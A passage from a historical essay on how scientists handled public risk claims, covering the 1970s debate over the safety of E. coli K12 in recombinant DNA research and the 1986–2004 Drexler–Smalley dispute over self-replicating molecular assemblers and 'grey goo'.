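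They also don't show that anyone doubted what he planned to tell the public. A scientist who sincerely thinks an epidemic is impossible, and knows that people fear one, has good reason to start by saying so. The omissions are more troubling. Participants at Bethesda also discussed how dangerous genes might pass from K12 to other bacteria, and one called some of these scenarios frightening. The guidelines also allowed work with microbes hardier than K12. According to Wright, the group tended to set such problems aside without resolving them.

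About 50 people attended the Falmouth workshop. On 14 July its chairman, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants had agreed unanimously that DNA inserts could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. Richard Goldstein, another organiser, wrote to correct the impression this gave. He accepted that K12 itself was unlikely to become epidemic, but would not call this impossible. He denied that the participants had agreed about the transfer of genes to wild strains, and wrote that the evidence made such transfer "a serious concern". Several others sent letters supporting him. Participants had also left open whether K12 could harm the person carrying it by making a toxin or a hormone, even if it never spread to others.

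Newspapers reported Gorbach's version, which the New York Times ran under the headline "No Sci-Fi Nightmare After All." The workshop's proceedings, which listed experiments still to be done, appeared eleven months later. In the meantime, the National Academy of Sciences went further than Gorbach and declared the risks of genetic engineering in general insignificant.

At Ascot, virologists considered what would happen if someone put the DNA of animal viruses into K12. They had almost no experimental results to go on, and one participant compared the discussion to an Aristotelian academy because they were building theories "based on no experiments whatsoever". Their final statement nonetheless described the hazard to the public as "so small as to be of no practical consequence". Another participant complained that anyone who raised a possible danger was shouted down with the claim that it had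 been ruled out at Falmouth.

That complaint is important evidence for drift. The scientists at Falmouth had not ruled out the transfer of genes from K12, but the proceedings were still unpublished, and most people knew about the meeting from Gorbach's letter summarizing it. If the participant was right, the letter that had helped calm politicians was now persuading other experts. Kuran and Sunstein describe much the same process among the residents of Love Canal, who judged a danger by what they heard others say about it. But we cannot tell from one recollection how many virologists changed their minds this way, and those who already understood K12 would have had independent reasons for confidence.

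### The letters of 1977

Curtiss set out his new view in an open letter to Fredrickson in April 1977. That month Charles Yanofsky, a geneticist at Stanford, also wrote to Fredrickson, asking him to remove all restrictions on experiments in the lowest risk class. In June, 137 scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, where the public warnings had begun four years earlier, signed a letter to Congress opposing the legislation. At another Gordon conference, 140 of the 164 participants signed a similar protest. Berg wrote in October to oppose a bill in the House of Representatives, and in February 1978 he drafted a public revision of his 1974 letter.

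The authors did not all make the same claim.

| Text | Claim about the danger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Curtiss, April 1977 | Putting foreign DNA into K12 "offers no danger whatsoever" | Looser NIH rules for K12 |
| Yanofsky, April 1977 | Years of ordinary genetic research have shown that the supposed hazards do not exist | No restrictions on the lowest risk class |
| Second Gordon conference letter, summer 1977 | "No indication of actual danger has been uncovered" | No new federal controls |
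| Berg, October 1977 | Present evidence does not support the early fear that dangerous new organisms would spread widely | Defeat of a House bill |
| Berg's draft, February 1978 | The earlier fears were exaggerated and unwarranted | No special legislation |

Curtiss made the strongest claim, but only about K12. The people who signed the second Gordon letter made a claim about the whole field, but it was weaker, since failing to find a danger does not show that there is none. Anyone who read the two quickly could conclude that scientists had proved the whole field safe.

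Several of the letter writers tried to recruit others. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 magazine article hostile to regulation, credits Curtiss with circulating many copies of his letter and presents the Gordon letter as a result. Yanofsky sent his letter to colleagues around the country and asked them to write to Fredrickson at once. So the letters that reached Washington that year were not independent judgments, and the 137 signatories had endorsed one text at one meeting. They were specialists in nucleic acids whose work was at stake, and few would have known much about epidemics.

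Berg's letter shows less sign of a shared script. It most closely matches his own draft of four months later, and he appears to have reused his own sentences. In both he wrote that infectious disease experts were in "virtually unanimous agreement" and that "a bit of foreign DNA" could not make K12 infectious. But he belonged to a small circle. Berg, Yanofsky, Cohen and Lederberg all worked at Stanford, and Lederberg (1977) also wrote to senators that June to warn of a threat to scientific freedom.

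Berg never published the draft. The legislation was already failing, so he no longer needed it.

### Mouse DNA in living bacteria

Stanley Cohen tried to show that gene splicing also occurs in nature. In 1977 he and Shing Chang mixed fragments of mouse DNA with K12 and found that the bacteria took some in. A restriction enzyme inside the living cells then allowed the mouse DNA to join DNA that the bacteria already carried. Until then, biologists had made such combinations in test tubes. On 6 September Cohen wrote to Fredrickson that the molecules biologists spliced together were only "selected instances of a process that occurs by natural means".

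Bacteria in the gut live among dead cells and scraps of food, so they constantly encounter foreign DNA. If he was right, they would have produced huge numbers of combinations over millions of years, and any that could easily cause a plague would probably have done so already.

The experiment supported only half of this argument. Chang and Cohen showed that a living bacterium can join mouse DNA to its own once the DNA is inside, but not that the DNA gets in without a biologist's help. To get it in, they had to treat the bacteria with a calcium salt and then suddenly raise their temperature by 42°C. Curtiss had argued in April that if K12 died and released its foreign DNA, other bacteria would be unlikely to absorb it, because they would seldom meet such a combination of salt and heat in nature.

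The two arguments, which Druker treats as contradictory, can both be true. Curtiss needed uptake to be rare and Cohen needed it to be common, and it can be rare in a laboratory release but common worldwide because the world has so many bacteria. Suppose that each year one bacterium in a million billion takes up foreign DNA and keeps it. Among the thousand billion bacteria that a careless laboratory might release, this would happen about once in a thousand years. Among a hundred billion billion bacteria in human guts, it would happen 100,000 times a year. But nobody had measured the real rate, and an experiment that forced the DNA in could not measure it. Even a high rate would not show that every gene a biologist might choose had already been tested in nature.

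Cohen announced the result before a journal had published it. He called this unusual and explained that the work was important for regulation. The result reached Congress when it could help the lobbyists opposing Kennedy's bill. A group of biologists had met Kennedy within a week of the Falmouth workshop, but he had refused to drop the bill. Harvard hired two professional lobbyists, and university presidents joined a group called Friends of DNA. On 27 September Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill, saying that "the information before us today differs significantly" from what his committee had known. Druker reports that Kennedy relied mainly on Cohen's experiment.

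Senator Kennedy changed his position partly because of an inference the data could not support. In December, after he had given up on the legislation, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer pointed out to Fredrickson's advisers how artificial the experimental conditions had been. Hostility between the chairman of a House committee and the chairman of its subcommittee also contributed to the legislation's failure, according to the science journalist Victor McElheny's account in Xconomy.

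### A mouse virus in K12

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led the most direct test of the fear that had made Berg shelve his SV40 experiment. Their team used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters. They spliced its DNA into K12, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked the mice for signs of infection.

The mice did not become infected when the bacteria carried a single copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid. But injections of a bacterial virus carrying two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, or of that virus's DNA, could infect mice. The difference makes biological sense because polyoma needs its DNA in a closed ring, and splicing a single copy into a plasmid breaks the ring. A mouse cell can make a complete ring much more easily from two neighbouring copies.

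The results appeared in 1979, and scientists drew opposite conclusions from them. Supporters of looser rules compared the spliced DNA with polyoma virus itself. By that measure, cloning had made the virus far less infectious, so handling the DNA in K12 was safer than handling the virus. Rosenberg and Simon disputed this reassuring interpretation in *Nature* that December. Their objection is plausible because some infections did occur. Polyoma does not normally travel inside a bacterial virus, so even a weak infection by that route was new, and the experiment had been meant to find out whether that could happen.

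The comparisons answer different questions. A researcher who must work with polyoma DNA is safer keeping it in K12. People living near the laboratory would care more about whether the bacteria could give an animal a disease that bacteria had never carried before. The experiment was mostly reassuring about that, because the infections followed injection, and people would be injected with a laboratory organism only in a needle accident. But it tested only one virus in mice, which was too little evidence to declare every viral gene safe.

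Informed people still disagreed widely, as two letters to Fredrickson that month show. On 17 December Berg told him that expert opinion and all the risk experiments had shown K12 to be secure. On 29 December Goldstein, who had by then joined the NIH's advisory committee, told him that most of the NIH's own results suggested otherwise. He cited the polyoma work and tests in which supposedly disabled bacteria had survived in people better than expected. In other studies, *E. coli* had lasted longer than predicted in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. Nobody had yet tested whether K12 could pass genes to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that make up most of the gut's population.

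Several results were worse than the experts had predicted, as Goldstein said, but they did not by themselves show that the bacteria were dangerous. A bacterium may survive a few days longer than expected and still be unable to settle in the gut or cause disease. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all the experiments to its lowest level of concern.

### The case for the scientists

Wright's account doesn't explain why the scientists turned out to be right if their change of view was so political. Their defenders answer that the change came from expertise. Most of the biologists who raised the alarm in 1974 knew little about infection, as some of them had admitted at Asilomar. The people who advised them in 1976 and 1977 had studied epidemics for years. A biochemist hearing for the first time what was already known about gut bacteria could reasonably lower his estimate of the danger without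 waiting for another experiment.

The rules also made evidence harder to get. In the preface to his memoir of the controversy, Fredrickson complains that Asilomar's restrictions "hobbled" attempts to measure the risks they were meant to control. Anyone who wanted proof of safety before relaxing the rules had to wait for experiments that the rules had made slow and expensive.

Scientists also argued from experience, but they did so too early. Berg's 1978 draft mentioned more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm. If each investigation had carried a 1.2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 250. So the record could rule out frequent accidents but not the rare catastrophes that people feared. Researchers also had not monitored laboratory workers' health closely enough to detect slow diseases such as cancer,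 which was why the Cambridge board had asked for such monitoring.

The same argument is much stronger now, because biologists have spliced genes in laboratories all over the world for decades and no epidemic has followed. In his foreword to the memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters writes that, with hindsight, recombinant DNA research did not pose unique dangers. He also thinks Asilomar and the NIH rules delayed the field by two or three years at most. Russell (1984) wrote more cautiously in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* that the accepted view was that the risks were "somewhat less" than people had first conceived.

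### Right about K12, careless about the rest

The order of events supports the scientists' case on K12 and weakens it elsewhere. The specialists' knowledge of the strain and the tests on volunteers came before the Gordon and Berg letters. But the virologists at Ascot reached their confident conclusion about a year before the polyoma results that could have supported it. Yanofsky complained that the guidelines had imposed new precautions without any new information, and he based his request on decades of ordinary genetics. He seems never to have shared the alarm. Some of the profession's apparent change of mind probably came from people like him, who spoke up once they saw what the warnings had led to.

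Private letters give little reason to think that the leading scientists secretly feared K12. In a letter from the NIH on 21 June 1977, Fredrickson confided to Lederberg that he had been too optimistic about limiting the damage to science from "the hurricane of political action". He described a meeting with Kennedy's staff as chilling, praised Lederberg's letter to a senator, and urged him to do more. His fear of Congress was awkward for the man in charge of the safety rules, but it does not suggest that he was hiding a worry about bacteria. Park and Thacher also mention a report that workers in one typical laboratory often ignored the guidelines, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had privately feared infection.

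Berg was, if anything, more measured in private than in the draft he had written for the public, where he called the early fear exaggerated and unwarranted. He told Fredrickson in December 1979 that in 1974 his group had imagined experimenters using many strains of *E. coli*, some able to live in people, and plasmids that moved easily between bacteria. He doubted that they would have raised the issue as they did if they had known that everyone would settle on K12 and safer plasmids. On this account, the early fear was reasonable, and the work had since become safer.

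Participants at Bethesda and Falmouth talked freely about genes escaping into other bacteria, but politicians and reporters heard almost entirely about epidemics. Nobody needed to lie for this to happen, and Gorbach's main statement was true. But Goldstein's correction reached far fewer people, and few of those who repeated the good news mentioned the correction.

Scientists were also less critical of evidence they welcomed. Cohen's supporters accepted an experiment under artificial conditions as proof of what happens in nature. Yet those who wanted looser rules played down the infections in Rowe and Martin's mice because those infections had also required an artificial route. Curtiss was an honourable exception. When tests showed that his own weakened bacteria survived in people better than he had expected, he pointed this out to Fredrickson.

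The most serious fault was drawing too broad a conclusion from K12's weakness. That weakness was a good reason to relax the rules for K12, but not to stop worrying about hardier microbes or organisms designed to live outdoors. It was even less relevant to the objection that Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put to Berg on television in March 1977. Signer was concerned about the genetic engineering of people and asked "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". Berg dismissed such arguments as facetious. The citizens on the Cambridge board took them more seriously, although the council had asked them only about health and safety. They wrote in their final report that scientists should not settle such questions among themselves.

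## The Drexler–Smalley dispute over molecular machines, 1986 to 2004

The geneticists who argued about K12 could feed the bacterium to volunteers and see whether it survived, but the engineer K. Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley had no comparable test because they were arguing about a machine that nobody had built. Drexler thought it was possible and potentially catastrophic, while Smalley thought it was impossible and worried that frightening stories about it would turn people against nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of nanometres (billionths of a metre).

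### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed the molecular assembler, a machine that builds objects by placing reactive molecules mechanically. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random until some react. An assembler would instead use an arm to press one reactive molecule against a chosen spot on the object it was building. Once a bond had formed, the arm would fetch the next molecule. Drexler expected such machines to build almost anything, precisely and without pollution. He set out the engineering six years later in *Nanosystems*, which proposed building motors and gears out of diamond-like carbon, according to Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail*.

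A single assembler would be too slow to be useful, so Drexler imagined assemblers that could also copy themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, quotes his estimate. If a self-copying machine contained one billion atoms and could place a million atoms a second, it would finish a copy in a thousand seconds, or about a quarter of an hour. Both machines would then make further copies.

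After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be about 69 billion machines. If they were made of carbon and never ran out of material or energy, they would together weigh a tonne in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two. They would run out, but machines that could digest living things might consume a great deal first. Drexler warned of a scenario he called grey goo, in which tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

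Drexler (2004) explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he had included the warning on purpose because he feared too much public enthusiasm. People might be so taken with the prospect of curing cancer or doing without fossil fuels that they ignored the dangers, so he described a worst case for them to consider alongside the benefits. He also argued that the United States and its allies had to research the technology vigorously because others might abuse it. His emphasis on danger therefore supported the case for funding as well as for caution, though nothing suggests that he doubted what he wrote.

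### Public money and public alarm

Smalley was at first a sympathetic critic. He read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later said it had started him in nanotechnology. In 1996 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. The following year he gave the keynote talk at a conference of the Foresight Institute, an organisation Drexler co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies.

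Pescovitz interviewed Smalley there for the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Smalley called the institute's followers a fan club and said that assemblers faced two problems, "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He was not sure the followers appreciated how big these problems were. But he said that if the assembler's finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at its end, "then I think you can do it". When Pescovitz asked how long the field would take to get going, Smalley said there was no sensible way to tell.

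Two events in early 2000 gave Smalley more reason to care what the public thought. In January President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), which coordinates nanotechnology research funded by federal agencies. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* describes its launch. Smalley had long campaigned for such a national programme. The NNI depended on Congress for its money, which came to $961 million by the 2004 fiscal year.

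In April, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) in Wired magazine. In it he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Ball writes in *Techno-pipe dreams* that nanotechnology troubled Joy most, particularly the version he had read about in *Engines of Creation*. Joy wanted researchers to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, and he proposed limits on nanotechnology just as the field's leaders were asking for public money.

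Smalley replied in an official report on the social implications of nanotechnology, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. He acknowledged the fear that nanotechnology might be humanity's undoing, but called self-copying robots "an impossible, childish fantasy". He wrote that people should not let this "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away, and that the NNI should go forward. He also promised that building "one atom at a time" offered the best hope of relieving human suffering, and could draw young people to science as nothing had since Sputnik. Smalley thus kept much of Drexler's promise, but denied that the machine meant to deliver it, or the dangers it posed, were possible.

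### Why copying matters so much

Smalley put his case to general readers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American. He wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. Finney (2001) copied the main passages to an internet mailing list in August, when the issue reached subscribers.

For the sake of argument, Smalley let an assembler place up to a billion atoms a second, a thousand times Drexler's rate. Chemists measure quantities in moles, and a mole of carbon atoms weighs 12 grams and contains about 6.02 × 10²³ of them. One machine would therefore need

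6.02 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁹ atoms per second ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds ≈ 19 million years

to assemble a mole of atoms. At Drexler's slower rate it would need 19 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed.

The result is very different if the machine can copy itself. In a passage of the article that Fellows quotes in a student essay, Smalley assumed that the machine contained a billion atoms and could therefore build a copy of itself in one second. The table shows the calculations using both men's figures.

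| | Drexler's figures | Smalley's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms placed per second | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Time to build one copy | 1,000 seconds | 1 second |
| Time for one machine to assemble a mole | 19 billion years | 19 million years |
| Time for 60 doublings | about 17 hours | 1 minute |
| Time for the resulting machines to assemble a mole | half a second | half a thousandth of a second |

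Sixty doublings would turn one self-copying assembler into more than a billion billion, so the thousandfold difference between the speeds the two men assumed hardly matters. An assembler that cannot copy itself, and that nobody can mass-produce in some other way, is useless for manufacturing and harmless as a weapon. The benefits Drexler promised and the disaster he warned of both depended on self-copying, so anyone who could show that it was impossible could rule out the danger without studying it.

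The size of the machines also matters, as Smalley had pointed out in 1997. Billions of machines a thousandth of a millimetre across would fit in a coffee cup, but if each took up a cubic centimetre, the cup would hold only a few hundred, and they would take years to make anything.

### Fingers, enzymes and solvents

Smalley's two objections start from the way atoms bond. The electrons that hold a molecule together respond to every atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom also disturbs its neighbours. He had told Pescovitz that a reaction usually involves 10 or 20 atoms and that each can move in three directions, which gives as many as 60 movements to control. A machine with an arm for each atom would need to fit all the arms into a space about a nanometre wide, but the arms are too fat because they are made of atoms themselves. They are also too sticky, because the atom an arm carries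 will tend to bond to the arm and will often not come off in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter in the spring of 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and three more that the two men had exchanged. It appeared in the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News on 1 December.

In his opening letter, Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, saying he had never proposed such fingers. Since 1981 he had written about positioning whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the cell structures that build proteins.

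Smalley apologised for any offence and welcomed what he took to be Drexler's agreement that the fingers were impossible. He thought the same objection applied to whole molecules, since each brings several atoms that need controlling. He accepted that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would replace damaged ones. He also said that enzymes work only in water, and that living things have never made silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He asked Drexler to describe the new chemistry if he had a different liquid in mind, or none.

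In his second letter, Drexler described factories without enzymes or roaming robots, in which conveyors would carry molecules to devices that pressed them together. The machinery would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were needed. If a step gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups of atoms, or build something different. He expected well-chosen steps to run millions of times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. He based this on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which he said had survived a decade of scrutiny.

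Smalley replied that a robot arm pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He argued that the arm would need something very like an enzyme to control so many atoms, that an enzyme would need a liquid, and that if the liquid were water, the range of products could not be much broader than "the meat and bone of biology". He added that Drexler, having offered no working strategy, must implicitly agree that the idea could not work.

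That last inference is bad, because a missing design shows only that a problem is hard or that few people have worked on it. Smalley was also wrong about water. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, a partisan defence of Drexler, cites a 1984 paper in *Science* by Zaks and Klibanov on enzymes that work in organic solvents with almost no water, and notes that some enzymes act on vapours. But an enzyme that works in a dry solvent is far from being a machine that can build a laser.

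Drexler's appeal to a decade of scrutiny is not much better. Few chemists had examined *Nanosystems* closely, and critics cannot easily refute calculations about a device when nobody can make its parts. He had also brought up enzymes himself, then treated Smalley's questions about them as irrelevant.

### The case that Smalley was right

Smalley's main objection was that putting a molecule in the right place does not guarantee the right reaction. Chemists had good reason to consider this a serious problem, and the burden of proof was on Drexler. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who read the book around 1990 and was once persuaded by it, wrote in the July 2026 revision of his notebook *Nanotechnology* that molecular technology has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He doesn't attribute this to stupidity or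 stubbornness, and he notes that even people Drexler inspired ended up using methods that were wetter and more random than rigid machinery.

Two experiments from 2026 allow a more direct test of the argument about fingers. Both come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Ralph Merkle, an old ally of Drexler's in this dispute. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon chip. They fixed small upright molecules to a surface, each with a carbon pair at its tip under a protective iodine atom. They removed the iodine with a voltage, switched the voltage off, and moved the chip towards one of the molecules until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they drew the chip back, the carbon pair broke away from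 the molecule and stayed on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The Ottawa team arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X, and built four-atom chains by adding a second pair to one already in place. They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, without a liquid or an enzyme. The team has now done, on a very small scale, what Smalley dismissed in 2003, when he said that Drexler was living in a "pretend world" if he thought a robot arm could put atoms where he wanted them in a vacuum.

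The companion experiment supports Smalley's view more. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, without first preparing the spot where the carbon would go. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the other attempts it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip, which is roughly what Smalley meant by "sticky fingers".

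The team then designed a new molecule for removing silicon, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon to strengthen the bond that had been breaking. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Stickiness is therefore a real problem, but chemists can adjust it by choosing which bond is weakest. Drexler had argued for much the same remedy when he wrote of changing the reactants and their surroundings.

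The list of reliable reactions is still short. The Ottawa group can add carbon pairs and remove silicon or hydrogen atoms from one kind of surface. Errors also accumulate. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a ten-step sequence has a 48 per cent chance of finishing without an error, and a hundred-step sequence has less than one chance in a thousand. Drexler's self-copying machine had a billion atoms, so even one error per million steps would leave a thousand misplaced atoms in every copy. A good design could tolerate or repair some of them, and Blue and colleagues made a first attempt at repair by removing a few stray silicon atoms. But nobody has shown that a machine could correct errors on that scale, let alone copy itself.

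Smalley was probably right that Drexler underestimated the chemistry, and right that grey goo was no reason to delay research in 2001. But the two barriers he named were not fundamental, as he had claimed they were. He had an expert's sound reasons for pessimism about a difficult project, and he presented them to the public as proof that it was impossible.

### Frightened children and false reassurance

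At the end of his last letter, Smalley turned from chemistry to the public. He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had been asked to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he had read the best 30. Nearly half of the 30 writers assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He asked other chemists to help him show children that although the future held real risks, there would be "no such monster" as the self-copying robot.

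About fifteen essays from one school district are weak evidence of public panic, but Smalley's concern for the children seems sincere. It gave him a reason to want Drexler to be wrong, but it has no bearing on whether Drexler was wrong. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society that wanted the government to examine Drexler's ideas, complained in 2004 that Smalley had replaced scientific reasoning with an emotional appeal. This complaint is unfair because the rest of Smalley's letter is mostly about chemistry.

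In the opening letter, Drexler had written that Smalley apparently feared that the warnings would hinder funding, and was trying to "calm the public through false claims of impossibility". He said this would "inevitably fail" and would expose Smalley's colleagues to "a destructive backlash". Both men therefore used the fear of backlash as an argument, though Smalley expected backlash to follow from talk of danger and Drexler expected it to follow from denial.

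No backlash on that scale occurred, and surveys have found little public hostility to nanotechnology. This doesn't settle whether Drexler was right, because he was predicting how people would react when they learned that the reassurance was false, and nobody has built an assembler that would show them it was.

Stanley Williams, who directed quantum science research at Hewlett-Packard, shared Smalley's worry about public opinion. Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology's Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004) quotes him as saying that turning the public against nanotechnology was "the biggest danger we face in this field". He said of grey goo that "no one with half a brain takes that seriously".

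Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's own university, also thought about public trust but drew a different lesson. She thought the producers of genetically modified crops had lost that trust by belittling people's concerns, and she wanted her field to do better. Recent results suggested that fullerenes, the molecules that had won Smalley his prize, collected in the brains of fish. "We expected them to be inert. They're not," she said. She openly reported both this finding and a simple way to make fullerenes non-toxic, and argued that testing for such effects made the field stronger.

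The NNI was then spending 11 per cent of its budget, or about $106 million a year, on research into health and the environment. Nanotechnology's leaders sensibly investigated the hazards of particles that companies were already making, so they did not conceal risks in general. But most of them treated the hazards of assemblers as a joke.

### The study that changed its subject

Drexler repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, his later name for production with assemblers. He nearly got one in 2003, when a version of the nanotechnology bill before Congress called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing and, if possible, a timeline and a research agenda. According to The New Atlantis, a late change replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly". The bill became law on 3 December, two days after Chemical & Engineering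 News published the exchange of letters.

The two terms mean very different things. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without outside direction, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. Chemists had been using the process for years, so a study of whether it was feasible could not answer Drexler's question. The statement of task published by the National Academies repeats the wording of the act.

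Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed them as "denizens of their mom's basements" who had dreamed up a conspiracy. But another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. This shows that the industry lobbied against the study, but not that the lobbying caused the change or that fear of public alarm motivated it. Companies selling products such as stain-resistant trousers might simply have found Drexler's ideas embarrassing.

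The members of Congress who voted to fund the NNI seem to have found Drexler's grander vision attractive. Representative Michael Burgess told the House in November 2003 that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". At least some of the support for the NNI therefore rested on an idea that Smalley, the initiative's best-known scientist, was calling a fantasy.

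The review committee held a workshop in February 2005 and found that self-assembly was feasible. It then chose to go beyond its instructions and consider whether manufacturers could build complex systems with molecular precision. *A Matter of Size*, the committee's 2006 report for the National Research Council, concludes that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems might eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee found the ideas hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

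The committee did not endorse Drexler's claim that established physics already showed his factories would work, but it also named no fundamental barrier of the kind Smalley had asserted. It reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers, much less certain than Smalley and Williams had sounded in public, thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do.

The advice to fund demonstrations was sound, but it did not solve the old problem of how Drexler's supporters could get funding. *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, Hughes's openly pro-Drexler account, describes a panel discussion in which the NNI's defenders said that Drexler could not have money for experiments without a feasibility study, or a feasibility study without experiments. Drexler told Physics Today that young researchers were hearing that they would damage their careers if they worked on molecular manufacturing.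 If he was right, the field's hostility partly caused the lack of experiments that the committee noted. But he offered no figures, and young chemists had other reasons to avoid a project that might take decades.

### Drexler plays down grey goo

In June 2004 Drexler himself tried to calm people's fears. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. The publisher's announcement, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), blamed talk of runaway machines for fears that had "long hampered rational public debate". The Foresight Institute's release, *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004), called the fear of grey goo "overactive".

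Phoenix and Drexler argued that a manufacturing system must be able to make more manufacturing systems to produce large quantities quickly, but it does not have to consist of tiny independent robots that find their own food. A desktop factory could build the parts for a second factory while bolted to a table and supplied with purified chemicals, and nothing inside it could survive outside. Drexler compared it to a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a printer. He argued that because this design is simpler and more efficient, nobody would have an incentive to do the difficult work of building anything like a runaway replicator.

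Drexler's technical view probably changed too early to have been an attempt to escape the backlash. He had described desktop factories in *Nanosystems* in 1992, and he wrote in 2004 that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun discarding small self-copying machines more than a decade earlier. But he was slow to correct the public picture, and by his own account he should have started describing factories sooner. He also regretted the scenario's name, and wrote that it would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He wished he had described the same risk in duller terms, clearly because he feared the public's reaction.

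Unlike Smalley, Drexler still said that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators, and he now put more weight on deliberate acts, including making weapons, in a world of economic and military competition. This concern is hard to reconcile with his reassurance, because a lack of commercial incentive is a good reason to expect few accidents but would not stop someone who wanted a weapon. Newspapers also had trouble with the distinction between accidents and deliberate misuse. The Sydney Morning Herald reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons.

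### "Never" in place of a risk assessment

An assessment of grey goo would have had to cover whether anyone could build an assembler, how much warning there would be, whether a self-copying machine could feed itself outdoors, and whether people could stop it. Smalley's answer to the first question was "never", which left no reason to pursue the others. The American government's programme, the NNI, seems to have relied on that claim instead of an assessment. It paid for research on particles in fish, but before the bill passed, assemblers were dropped from the one official study that might have begun to examine them.

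Other people did some of the work of studying grey goo. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls it "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the environment, and treats it as a hazard for engineers to analyse. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering included grey goo in a study due in the summer of 2004. There is no sign that Smalley tried to stop either group, and he could not have done so.

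It is hard to tell whether fear of backlash changed what Smalley believed. He was already describing fat and sticky fingers in 1997, before Joy's essay and the NNI, so he did not invent the objections to protect the NNI's budget. He is not known to have admitted in any letter or private remark that assemblers might work. But in 1997 he had told Pescovitz that an assembler with an enzyme at its fingertip could probably do the job, and by 2000 he was calling the idea impossible. No experiment in those three years explains the change. He may have thought harder about the limits of enzymes, as his letters of 2003 suggest, or he may have been polite to his hosts in 1997. His view may also have shifted gradually because he had begun defending a large public programme against a frightening story and had good reason to want the story to be false.

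Smalley had a better argument than impossibility, and he used it at least once. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley comments on runaway replicators* quotes him as calling out-of-control robots "a silly concern", but only "at the moment". He said almost anything seemed possible if one could put atoms in the right place, but it would not be simple or happen overnight, so there would be time to notice dangers as they arose. Smalley could have reassured Congress and the schoolchildren with that argument without having to prove that such a machine could never exist. It would also have given the government a reason to keep the study in the bill, because people can use that time only if someone is watching for dangers.

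## What scientists concluded from the rejection of genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2015

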